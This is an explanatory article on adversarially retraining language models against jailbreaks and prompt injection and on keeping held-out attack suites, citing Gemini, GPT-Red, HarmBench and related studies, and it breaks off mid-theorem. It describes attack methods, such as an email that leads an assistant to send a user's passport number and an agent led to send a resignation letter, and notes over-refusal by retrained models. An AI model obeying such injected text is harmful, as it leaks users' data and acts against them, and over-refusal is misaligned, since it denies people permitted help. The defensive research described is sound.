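# Curriculum-based adversarial retraining and held-out attack suites: fixing known vulnerabilities and measuring the risk that remains

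## What adversarial retraining does and why it needs unseen attacks

Adversarial retraining further trains an AI model on attacks that succeeded against it, each paired with the behaviour its developer wanted instead. Researchers devised the method for image classifiers in the 2010s. Companies now use it to harden chatbots and agents (language models that act through tools such as email or a web browser). Retraining usually makes the attacks in the training data succeed less often. To measure how far this improvement extends to other attacks, developers keep a held-out attack suite, a set of attacks they don't use to train the model or to guide its training.

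*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's work on its Gemini models, shows why the held-out suite is necessary. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to summarise the latest email, which comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the user's passport number, mentioned earlier in the conversation, to an outside address. Gemini 2.0, with no defences in place, often followed the instruction. For Gemini 2.5, the developers generated many thousands of successful hijackings, paired them with replies that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's, and trained the model on the pairs. They then replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

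That did not show how Gemini 2.5 would handle a message built differently. When the team searched for new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best email extracted the passport number in 53.6% of test conversations, and the best calendar invitation did so in 94.6%. The team had left the calendar tool out of the retraining data. Shi and colleagues write that without the new search they would have overestimated the model's robustness. The figures do not isolate the effect of retraining, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, and the team suspects that this helped some of the attacks. The figures also describe the model without the safeguards that Google adds in its products.

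### The basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph that a classifier puts in the wrong category because of changes too faint for a person to notice. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in content the model reads, such as the email above, to turn it away from the user's task. Papers use the last two terms differently. Shi and colleagues count a jailbreak as a "direct" prompt injection and call the email kind "indirect", while *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on OpenAI's automated attacker, treats jailbreaks as a separate class.

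A claim that a model is robust means little without an explicit threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, can change and knows. In the Gemini tests, the attacker controls the email but not the user's request and does not know the passport number in advance. The attacker can query the model and observe its output, and in some tests can also see the output's probabilities.

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a strategy, such as role-play, encoding the request in another format, or token-level optimisation (an automatic search over the fragments of text that a model reads). The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement. They matter because, for a model trained on role-play attacks, a new role-play attack is a much easier test than an attack from a family that was not in its training.

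The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the term refers to different quantities both between studies and within them. Some researchers count attempts, while others count goals and treat a goal as reached if any one of many attempts succeeds. These measures can differ greatly, since an attack that works on 2% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time. The 53.6% for Gemini is another measure, the share of test conversations in which the attacker's single best message gets the data out.

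Every such rate also depends on a judge, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. In the hijacked email example, a program can check whether the model called the email tool with the passport number in the message. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and Chouldechova and colleagues consider the judge an often highly imperfect stand-in for the criteria the developer cares about.

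### The min-max objective

Training against attacks has a standard mathematical form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work on image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, such as an image, and *y* is its correct label, with the pair drawn from 𝒟, the distribution of data the model will be used on. The symbol δ stands for a change to the input, and 𝒮 for the set of changes the threat model permits. The loss *L* grows as the model's output for *x* + δ gets further from *y*, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The inner "max" searches for the permitted change that produces the highest loss. 𝔼 averages that worst-case loss over the data,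 and the outer "min" adjusts the parameters to reduce the average. In practice, the training program alternates between the two steps. It attacks a batch of inputs, updates the model on the results, and then attacks the next batch with the updated model as the target.

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner search. It starts from a random permitted change, takes repeated small steps in a direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back into 𝒮 whenever a step leaves it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and trained with seven search steps per image. The trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of test images altered by a 20-step search.

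This form is appealing because if the loss were small for every change in 𝒮, no permitted attack could succeed. But that guarantee doesn't cover changes outside 𝒮. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits against changes up to a fixed size. The network stayed accurate under changes up to that size, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they were only slightly larger.

### A safe output in place of a fixed label

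A classifier should give the same label before and after the attacker's change. For language models, the requirement is different: the model should not produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) calls this output safety. The attacker can use any wording that triggers a harmful reply and has no reason to make it resemble an original input.

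The training objective changes accordingly. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, set out a version with three parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat{y})}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In the first bracket, *x* is a harmful request, *y* a safe reply such as a refusal, and ŷ a harmful reply, while *f* gives the probability that the model assigns to a reply. The inner search picks the change δ that makes the harmful reply most probable. Training then makes the safe reply more probable and the harmful one less probable. The last bracket covers ordinary conversations from a separate dataset, 𝒟ᵤ, and rewards useful answers. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced this three-part loss, found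 the last term necessary because without it a model can lower its loss by refusing everything. The attacker and the model also no longer optimize exactly the same quantity, since the search targets one particular harmful reply, whereas the classical search targets any increase in the loss.

Wallace and colleagues reward the model under attack for ignoring the injected instruction and finishing the user's task, because refusal is often the wrong response for an agent.

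The set 𝒮 is also much harder to define for text than for images, where a limit on pixel changes is a reasonable proxy for "looks the same to a person". For language models, researchers have used a fixed number of tokens added to the end of a request, or small shifts in the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent each token. Neither set represents ordinary rewording well, and Hu and colleagues point out that a model may refuse an elaborately optimised string and then comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense.

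### What a low training loss can hide

A model can do well on its training attacks and remain easy to attack for two reasons. The search for training attacks may have been too weak to find stronger attacks of the same kind. Or the training set may have missed whole kinds of attack, which a more thorough search around its existing examples would not have found.

Mądry and colleagues saw the effect of a weak search when they trained networks on attacks made in a single gradient step. With larger permitted changes, the one-step method produced such a narrow range of examples that the networks overfitted to them. The networks had no robustness against the multi-step search, although the training loss alone would have suggested that the training had succeeded.

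Hu and colleagues' experiments show both errors in a single open language model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. The researchers attacked each trained version with five methods on 100 harmful goals and counted a goal as lost if an attack produced a harmful reply. One method resubmits the request with many random alterations. In another, a second model takes a harmful reply and generates prompts that would fit it.

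| Training of the model | Goals lost to random alterations | Goals lost to generated prompts | Goals lost to at least one of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding search around a fixed set of prompts | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts, no search | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts with embedding search | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training with a search around fixed prompts stopped the random alterations but barely reduced the success of generated prompts. Training on generated prompts without a search had roughly the opposite effect. Against another model, trained on a mixture of token-level and embedding attacks, generated prompts still succeeded on 77% of the goals, so a more varied search was a poor substitute for more varied data.

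The 36% in the last row is weak evidence of how the model would handle a kind of attack that was absent from its training. Hu and colleagues made the training prompts with the same technique as the attack they tested, though they took the harmful requests from a different benchmark.

The Gemini results are uneven in a similar way. On the calendar tool, an attack that appends random tokens to the message succeeded 98.6% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and never against Gemini 2.5, while the success rate of an attack that rewrites the message in natural language fell only from 100% to 94.6%. A developer who had tested only with random tokens would have reported a complete fix. Testing a retrained model requires both a stronger search for attacks against that model, in case the earlier search was too weak, and attacks from families and settings that training never included, in case training missed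 some kinds of attack. A good score on one test doesn't make the other unnecessary.

### From image classifiers to agents

*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces adversarial training to Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2014 trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack during training, but multi-step attacks still broke their models. Huang and colleagues wrote the task as a min-max problem the same year. Shaham and colleagues tied it to robust optimisation, an older branch of mathematics, and Mądry and colleagues' multi-step search then became the standard method. Training on the strongest attacks from the start made models overfit to those attacks, and in 2018 Cai and colleagues proposed the first curriculum, which begins with weak attacks.

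Xhonneux and colleagues describe the first attempts to adversarially train language models that generate text as ineffective. They credit the first success to R2D2, a method that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 and that trains against optimised suffixes. Computing a single suffix can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. Xhonneux and colleagues instead searched for attacks over embeddings, which reduced the computation for the whole training by a factor of 299, and the resulting models also resisted attacks written in text. Their tests used only 40 harmful requests. They also found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, a failure known as over-refusal.

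Large developers now have language models write the attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each valid attack that worked, and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues say they did this because collections of attacks from human testers and real-world incidents are small, and models overfit to them, quickly learning their particular patterns while staying vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

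### The steps of the cycle

1. Developers fix the threat model and divide the known attacks. Training attacks go into the retraining data. Validation attacks stay out of the data but steer the training, for example by showing when to raise the difficulty. Nobody uses the held-out suite until the final test.
2. They generate many variants of the training attacks, a step known as proliferation, and pair each with the behaviour they want.
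3. They retrain the model, often on a curriculum that runs from weak attacks to strong ones, and mix in ordinary tasks to limit over-refusal.
4. They test the result on the held-out suite and on adaptive attacks, which testers optimise against the retrained model itself.
5. They estimate the residual risk, which is the chance, under a stated threat model and number of attempts, that attacks still succeed.
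6. They release the model or retrain it. Any held-out attack that enters the next round of training can no longer serve as an unseen one.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes part of this cycle for a browser agent in public use. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent against newly discovered attacks and rolled out the new version to all Atlas users. The post doesn't report how often old or new attacks succeed against that version, so it doesn't show how much risk remains. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

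Test suites also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI reported in the post accompanying *GPT‑Red* (2026), its paper on the automated attacker, that its latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness evaluations. Once every new model passes a suite, developers need new attacks to tell better models from worse ones.

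## Setting attacks aside before retraining starts

Developers need to divide their known attacks before they generate training data, because generation turns each attack into many near-copies. Suppose a team writes 50 variants of one malicious email, then assigns each one at random, with an 80% chance of going to training and a 20% chance of going to the test. For any variant in the test, the chance that none of the other 49 went into training is 0.2⁴⁹, or practically zero. The test then mostly measures how well the retrained model recognizes near-copies of its training examples.

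To avoid this, the team can keep each original attack and all its variants on the same side of the split. *Escalate or Close* (2026), which tests detectors of attacks on websites, splits one of its datasets by payload, the malicious string an attack carries, so that no payload appears on more than one side. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which compares prompt-injection detectors, keeps near-duplicate attacks on the same side and uses the same fixed split for every detector.

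Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a looser division inflates the result. He trained detectors to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. When he divided the prompts at random, so that every dataset contributed to both training and testing, a detector built on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.996. (AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.) When he withheld one whole dataset at a time for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912. The official test splits that came with some of the datasets did not reveal this drop. The detector scored 0.997 on them because their prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Fomin studied detectors rather than retrained models, but a retrained model could also learn a source's formatting instead of the attack.

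Harmless examples need the same care as attacks. In an earlier version of the data for *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, the attacks had a median length of about 20 words and the harmless documents about 120, so a classifier could score almost perfectly from length alone.

The withheld attacks must stay out of validation as well as training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) follows this rule, and its detector caught 99.98% of the attacks from withheld families. But all four families were designed to extract the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, so the score is little evidence of how well the detector would catch attacks with other goals.

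### Degrees of novelty

Held-out attacks can differ slightly or greatly from the training attacks, and test results support claims only about the kinds of difference tested. The examples below assume that the training data included emails disguised as security notices that tell an assistant to forward private files.

| What is new | Example | Claim that a low success rate supports |
|---|---|---|
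| Wording | The same false notice, rephrased | The model learned more than the exact text |
| Harmful goal | The notice asks for files to be deleted | The protection does not depend on the goals in training |
| Tool or setting | The notice arrives in a calendar invitation | The protection carries over to another channel |
| Variant of a known strategy | The message poses as a court order | The protection covers false authority more broadly |
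| Attack family | The instruction arrives in encoded text, which training never included | The protection extends to this untrained strategy |
| Attack algorithm | An automated search that training never used looks for new attacks | The model withstands this search, at the effort the testers allowed |

The order from nearest to farthest is only approximate. In the Gemini tests, the calendar tool, which was not in the retraining data, was much easier to attack than email.

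Developers often overlook the attacker's goal when they set attacks aside. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) treats the harm an attacker wants and the mechanism of the attack as separate dimensions, because one mechanism can serve many goals. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a public collection of attacks whose prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in the string added at the end. A detector could do well on this collection by recognising the request, so the study combined the same type of attack with 850 different requests.

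A new family of attacks is a harder test for a retrained model than a new attack goal. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found this in *HarmBench* with R2D2, their method of training a model against optimised suffixes. After the training, the suffix search succeeded in 5.9% of test cases, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with ordinary safety training. The retraining helped less against attacks in which another language model writes and revises the prompt.

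Even the ranking of defences can depend on the attack family used to test them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a safeguard that let through 3% of attempts by a genetic search, which mutates and recombines prompts, but about 19% of attempts when a language model drove the search. The language model tried a median of only 24 candidates per goal, while the genetic search tried 720. Another safeguard, a prompt that prepares the model to refuse, let through 75% of the genetic attempts and 7% of the language model's. A developer who tested these safeguards with only one attack family would choose the one that is weaker against the other family.

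An attack algorithm is a procedure for finding attacks, and one algorithm may produce several families. Testers have to run the algorithm against the retrained model, so the developer sets aside the search program, which must play no part in training or validation.

### Choosing the families to withhold

The choice of attack families can change the result more than the retraining does. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested five families on seven open models without retraining any of them. The models gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 7.7% of direct requests, 8.0% of attempts to override their instructions, 14.0% of role-play prompts, 53.4% of hypothetical framings and 62.3% of obfuscated prompts. A suite of the two weakest families would have averaged about 8%, and a suite of the two strongest about 58%. The exact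 rates are provisional because nobody had validated the judge that scored the answers against human labels.

A random draw prevents the team from choosing, knowingly or not, attack families that the model already handles. It also gives some basis for generalising to the other families on the list, but attackers do not draw from that list. With so few families, a random draw can easily be lopsided. The team can make this less likely by sorting the families into broad types and drawing from each.

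Withholding the most recently discovered attack families more closely simulates the attacks that people will invent after the model is trained. Recent attacks are also less likely to be in the model's pretraining data. But the newest families may resemble one another, and the model gets no training on attacks that people are currently using.

Withholding the most severe attack families lets the team test for the failures that would do the most harm. But this choice is also the hardest to defend, because the model isn't trained on those attacks. If the team adds them to the training before release, it releases a different model from the one it tested. One compromise is to train on some of the severe families and withhold others.

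The team can also withhold each family in turn. It retrains a fresh copy of the model on all the families but one, tests the copy on the missing family, and repeats this until every family has served as the test. If *A* is the training recipe, meaning the whole procedure that turns a set of attack families into a retrained model, and ℱ is the set of *K* families, the average result is

$$\hat{R}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathrm{ASR}\big(A(\mathcal{F}\setminus\{F_j\}),\,F_j\big)$$

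where ASR is the attack success rate of the withheld family *Fⱼ* against the copy that trained without it.

The individual results are often more useful than the average. When Fomin rotated datasets in this way, the detector caught 98.9% of the prompts in one withheld attack collection and 42.8% in another. Rotation also needs enough attacks in each family. *Escalate or Close* bases its main results on the three families with at least 1,000 test attacks and treats four smaller ones as case studies.

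Rotation tests the training recipe, not the released model. The formula contains *K* different models, and none of them is *A*(ℱ), the model trained on every family. After training that model, the team has no unseen family left to test it on. Statisticians call the same procedure cross-validation. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a related result for ordinary linear regression, that the procedure estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, not the error of the fitted model itself. They also found that the usual confidence intervals can be much too narrow, because each example is used for both training and testing. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) adds that the procedure tends to overstate the error somewhat, since each copy trains on less data than the final model.

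Some of what rotation reveals probably carries over to the released model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave small models from 75 pretraining runs the same safety training and recorded how often each failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The failure rates of two copies from one pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data. Copies from the same run differed only in the order of their safety-training examples, whereas rotation changes the examples themselves, so rotated copies could agree less. A new base model is a stronger reason to repeat the work. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model remained the best for only 27% of models from another pretraining run on the same data.

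Rotation also takes a lot of compute. Fomin's simple classifiers trained in minutes, but rotating through 20 families would mean retraining a language model 20 times. A team can rotate groups of families instead, which takes fewer retrainings. It can use rotation to compare recipes and keep a fixed set of families out of the rotation entirely, so that it still has unseen families for the release test.

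### Leaks and how to find them

**Near-duplicates.** The simplest check compares hashes, short fingerprints computed from each text. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses it to confirm that no text appears in two parts of its data. But changing one character changes the hash, so copies with small edits require a search for shared runs of tokens. Chang and colleagues used runs of eight tokens to remove benchmark prompts that also appeared in their safety-training data, which contained jailbreaks collected from the internet. This search can still miss paraphrases. To find those, a team can compare embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, and have a person read the closest pairs.

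A separate check tests whether prompts contain accidental clues to the dataset they came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. He recommends this as a routine test, because a model may be able to use any signal that makes the source this easy to identify.

Strictly separating training and test data can leave few attacks for testing. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) holds out whole datasets and removes duplicates within and between datasets. The held-out set contains 10,327 harmless prompts but only 376 malicious ones.

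**The generator can leak held-out attacks into training.** The language model that writes the training variants was probably trained on text about many published jailbreaks. When the team asks it for role-play attacks, it may add encoding, even if encoding is a withheld family. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that its generator needed a diversity requirement to keep it from repeating one template, but such a requirement could also push a generator into withheld families. The team should therefore classify the generated attacks by family instead of trusting the label in the request, compare them with the held-out suite, and discard any that match.

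**Public benchmarks in pretraining data.** An attack family withheld from retraining may still have appeared in the model's pretraining data. *Escalate or Close* makes this point about its pretrained detectors, whose providers do not fully document the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one guard model correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts and 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Earlier exposure to the public prompts may explain part of the difference, but the new prompts were also harder to recognise because they disguised their requests in professional contexts. A cleaner comparison would use new prompts of the same type and difficulty as the public ones. Testing the model both before and after retraining also helps to separate what retraining added from what the model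 already knew.

If engineers see the held-out results and change the training in response, they are using the suite as a validation set, even if none of its prompts entered the training data. Developers can guard against this by giving the suite to someone outside the training team and recording every use of it.

The choice of judge can leak information in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier studies had used the same judge to guide the search for attacks and to score the results. They supply a separate judge for each purpose. Compared with human labels, the two judges made 51 and 41 errors, and both were wrong on only 26 examples.

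The team should also choose the judge and the number of attempts before it sees any results, because otherwise it could pick the ones that give the result it wants. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. In another comparison, one attack led another by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

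### What public suites keep apart

HarmBench divides its 510 harmful goals into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Mazeika and colleagues forbid developers to tune attacks or defences on the test goals or on goals with the same meaning. HarmBench does not divide attack families in this way, so developers may train a model against an attack algorithm and then test it against the same algorithm with different goals, as Mazeika and colleagues did with R2D2. Such a result supports claims about new goals but not about new attack families.

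*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic to check for over-refusal. It takes 18% of the harmful goals from an older collection, AdvBench, and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. A developer who trains on HarmBench and tests on JailbreakBench may therefore be testing on some of the goals used in training. Chao and colleagues also publish successful attack prompts, partly so that others can use them for adversarial training, so a recent model may already have been trained on them.

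Researchers still use both suites as common reference points. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) makes sensible use of the older suite, HarmBench, which supplies the training goals and helps to select models, while the final scores come from other suites. Maple and colleagues, writing for the industry consortium MLCommons, warn that developers can train on open prompts and optimise against open judges, which raises scores without making models more robust.

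Maple and colleagues keep the attack prompts in their own benchmark private and let only authorised reviewers inspect them. They sort attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and assign each attack to its dominant mechanism. The first full version uses 12 attacks, at least one from each category, and 24 starting requests for each of 11 types of harm. MLCommons's general safety benchmark, AILuminate, has a public practice set and a private official test. Secrecy makes it harder to train on the prompts, but Maple and colleagues chose known techniques, so a developer may well have trained on the same families of attack.

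### An invented example with 20 families

A hypothetical company wants to retrain an email assistant against prompt injection and knows of 20 attack families. It withholds the two most recently discovered and four chosen at random from the other 18, then divides the remaining 14 at random between training and validation. It also divides the attackers' goals and the tools through which outside text reaches the assistant.

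| | Training | Validation | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack families | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Attackers' goals | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Tools | Email, documents, contacts | Task list | Calendar, web browser |

Each of the six held-out families has 100 prompts, which makes 600 in total. If every prompt combined a new family with a new goal and a new tool, the company could not tell which change had let an attack through. It therefore builds each family's 100 prompts from four groups of 25:

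- training goals with training tools
- held-out goals with training tools
- training goals with held-out tools
- held-out goals with held-out tools

If attacks succeed mainly in the two groups with held-out tools, the calendar and browser need attention whatever the family.

The company also reserves a few original attacks from each of the ten training families. These are not among the 600, and they test smaller differences from the training attacks, such as new wording or a new variant. If the reserved attacks fail and attacks from the six withheld families succeed, protection against an attack depends on having trained on its family.

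The training team receives the ten training families and starts generating variants only after this division. A separate employee holds the 600 prompts, compares the generated data with them and deletes any generated data that matches, without showing the team which prompts it matched. The team may rotate the 14 families it can see to compare training recipes. The held-out prompts stay closed until the team has chosen its final model.

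The company reports the two newest attack families separately from the four it drew at random, because only the random draw supports generalising to the rest of its list. The 600 prompts can show a good deal about these six families, but a claim about unseen families in general rests on a sample of six.

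## Generating training attacks from known vulnerabilities

Developers rarely catch enough real attacks to train on. A company may know of one email that made its assistant forward private files, while a retraining run needs hundreds or thousands of examples. To get more, developers use proliferation, in which a language model writes many variants of the few attacks set aside for training. Variants are easy to produce, but some fail as attacks, and careless training on them can teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

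### From one failure to a training set

Suppose the email was a false security notice. The team repeats the attack several times, because a model's output can vary from run to run. It records the attacker's goal, the strategy and the tool that delivered the message, then asks a language model for new messages that keep the strategy but change the goal, the wording or the setting. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced this technique for jailbreaks. Its generator summarised the strategy of an observed attack and wrote a variant aimed at a different harmful goal.

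Some of their variants changed the goal of the original attack. One was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to build an emergency warning device from household items. Training a model to refuse such a prompt teaches it to refuse a harmless request. Another variant changed the goal from identity theft to self-harm. This kind of change can leak a held-out goal into the training data.

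The team therefore runs each variant against the current model, and a judge checks that the attack succeeds and still pursues the intended goal. Hu and colleagues tested how much it matters to select effective prompts. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful goals, then trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 16 most effective prompts per goal and another on the 16 least effective. When they attacked both copies with prompts from the same generator, the copy trained on the most effective prompts withstood the attack on 78% of goals, compared with 39% for the other. Both copies answered harmless requests at the same rate. Training on just one effective prompt per goal gave 46%, which was still better than training on the 16 least effective.

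Selection also makes the data specific to the current model. A variant that fails now may work after retraining, so rejected variants are worth keeping and retesting later.

Each surviving attack needs a response for the model to learn. For a harmful request, this is usually a refusal. For an injected instruction, it is a response that completes the user's task, as in Google's training pairs for Gemini. If an assistant learned to refuse any email containing an injection, attackers could easily stop it from working.

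Xhonneux and colleagues used harmful requests that were mostly blunt commands, and paired each with the same one-line refusal. In conversation, their models and the suffix-trained R2D2 would refuse a command but answer the same request when it was phrased as a polite question, whether or not the content was harmful. For example, R2D2 refused a command to tell a story but answered a polite request for dangerous instructions. The models had partly learned to recognise a style of phrasing instead of harm.

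Harmless look-alikes, which are ordinary inputs that share the attacks' surface features, guard against such shortcuts. For the email assistant, they would include real security notices, messages that discuss file sharing, and cases where the user does want files forwarded. The attacks also need to vary in style, so that no style predicts the right response.

Some harmless requests that look harmful must be kept out of training, just as some attacks are. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a model protected by a defence called circuit breakers answered 67% of the requests in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to expose over-refusal. The unprotected model answered slightly fewer, but the defence's developers had used XSTest in training.

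The last step is to check diversity. One method is to compare the prompts' embeddings. A lower average similarity means a more varied set. Hu and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.178 among their generated prompts, where identical prompts would score 1. Prompts made with optimised suffixes or random alterations scored higher, as expected, since these methods keep the original request and extend or scramble it. The team should also count strategies, because prompts about 50 different crimes may look varied by this measure even if they all use one trick.

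### Retraining an input filter

Peng and colleagues wanted to know how well a developer could defend against an attack strategy after seeing only a few examples of it. They took six published strategies, including encoded requests, gradual escalation over several turns, and many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. For each strategy, Llama 3.1 70B made 1,000 attempts to write a variant. The researchers then compared five defences on three target models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B:

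- fine-tuning an input filter, a separate model that reads each prompt and decides whether to block it
- showing the filter the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt
- training a simple classifier on the embeddings of prompts
- having a language model write text patterns that match the attacks
- adding a defensive instruction to the end of the user's prompt

Fine-tuning the filter, Llama Guard 2, worked best. After the researchers had observed one example of each strategy, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same versions of the strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on unseen variants.

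The second figure is the better guide to what happens when attackers adapt, but the variants were not very new. They all belonged to strategies that the filter had trained on. The unseen encoding attack used a different code, the unseen many-shot attack used more examples, and the unseen escalation attack encoded the user's messages. The result supports a claim about further variants of these six strategies, but provides little evidence about other strategies.

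It also describes retraining only the filter. The language model behind it stayed the same, so any attack that got past the filter could exploit the same weaknesses as before. However, a filter needs only a label for each training prompt instead of a full response, and a developer can update it without changing how the main model writes.

The developer can also adjust the threshold at which the filter blocks a prompt. Peng and colleagues set it to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. On test prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT queries, refusals rose only slightly. But the harmless half of the training data also came from WildChat, and they think this partly explains why the increase was small.

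Much of the filter's improvement came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained it only on the observed attacks, repeated to fill a dataset of the usual size, the average attack success rate across seen and unseen variants was 12%. When they trained it on variants generated with 1,000 attempts per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. The two datasets were the same size, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference.

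The generator's quality mattered less. Moving from an 8-billion-parameter generator to a 405-billion-parameter one lowered the success rate of attacks on the filter by about 40%, though not every increase in capability helped. Generating more variants roughly halved the success rates of attacks on the text patterns and the embedding classifier, but barely helped the defensive instruction.

The training sets contained 5,000 to 6,000 attacks, about as many as the generator had attempted, so Peng and colleagues appear to have kept the failed attempts. The filter still did well, perhaps because it could learn the form of a strategy from a variant with a muddled goal. Such errors may do more harm to a model that must learn when to refuse.

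This approach depends on someone noticing the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that developers can detect harmful outputs after sending them, and they warn that a quick fix is inadequate if one harmful output can cause serious damage. They also leave open whether attackers who know about the defence could design attacks that evade it.

Later studies of filters suggest that developers will need to keep updating them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate which jailbreaks people used during 2023. The dominant jailbreaks changed over the year, although votes are only a proxy for use. *DecipherGuard* (2025) applied ten types of jailbreak to 1,879 unsafe prompts. The filter LlamaGuard caught 82% of the original prompts and 57% of the jailbroken versions.

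Google and OpenAI have gone beyond filters and now train their main models on generated attacks.

### Working backwards from a harmful answer

Proliferation produces attacks that resemble the ones a developer has already seen. Hu and colleagues looked for a way to generate training prompts that cover more of the ordinary language an attacker might use. They describe the problem as a gap between two averages:

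$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big],\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a harmful reply, and ℓ_rob is the worst-case loss from the min-max objective. The population robust risk, on the left, averages this loss over q̃, the distribution of natural prompt-reply pairs in which the reply is harmful. The empirical robust risk, on the right, averages it over the *n* examples in the training set. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the empirical risk, which leaves out any kind of attack missing from the training set.

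To sample from more of q̃, Hu and colleagues start with a harmful reply and generate prompts that could have led to it. Most language models write from left to right, so they are suited to producing a reply from a prompt but not the reverse. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The researchers gave one such model, LLaDA 8B, the harmful reply and had it fill in the missing prompt 1,000 times for each goal. They tried these prompts on the target model, scored its replies with a judge and kept the best 16 prompts per goal, 1,600 in all. During training, they searched for harmful shifts in the embeddings around each prompt. They call the whole method Distributional Adversarial Training.

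A theorem connects the generator to the population risk. Let *M* be a limit on the size of the loss, and let ε be a limit on the average total variation distance between the generator's prompts and natural prompts for the same harmful reply. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, so it is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not overlap. Then

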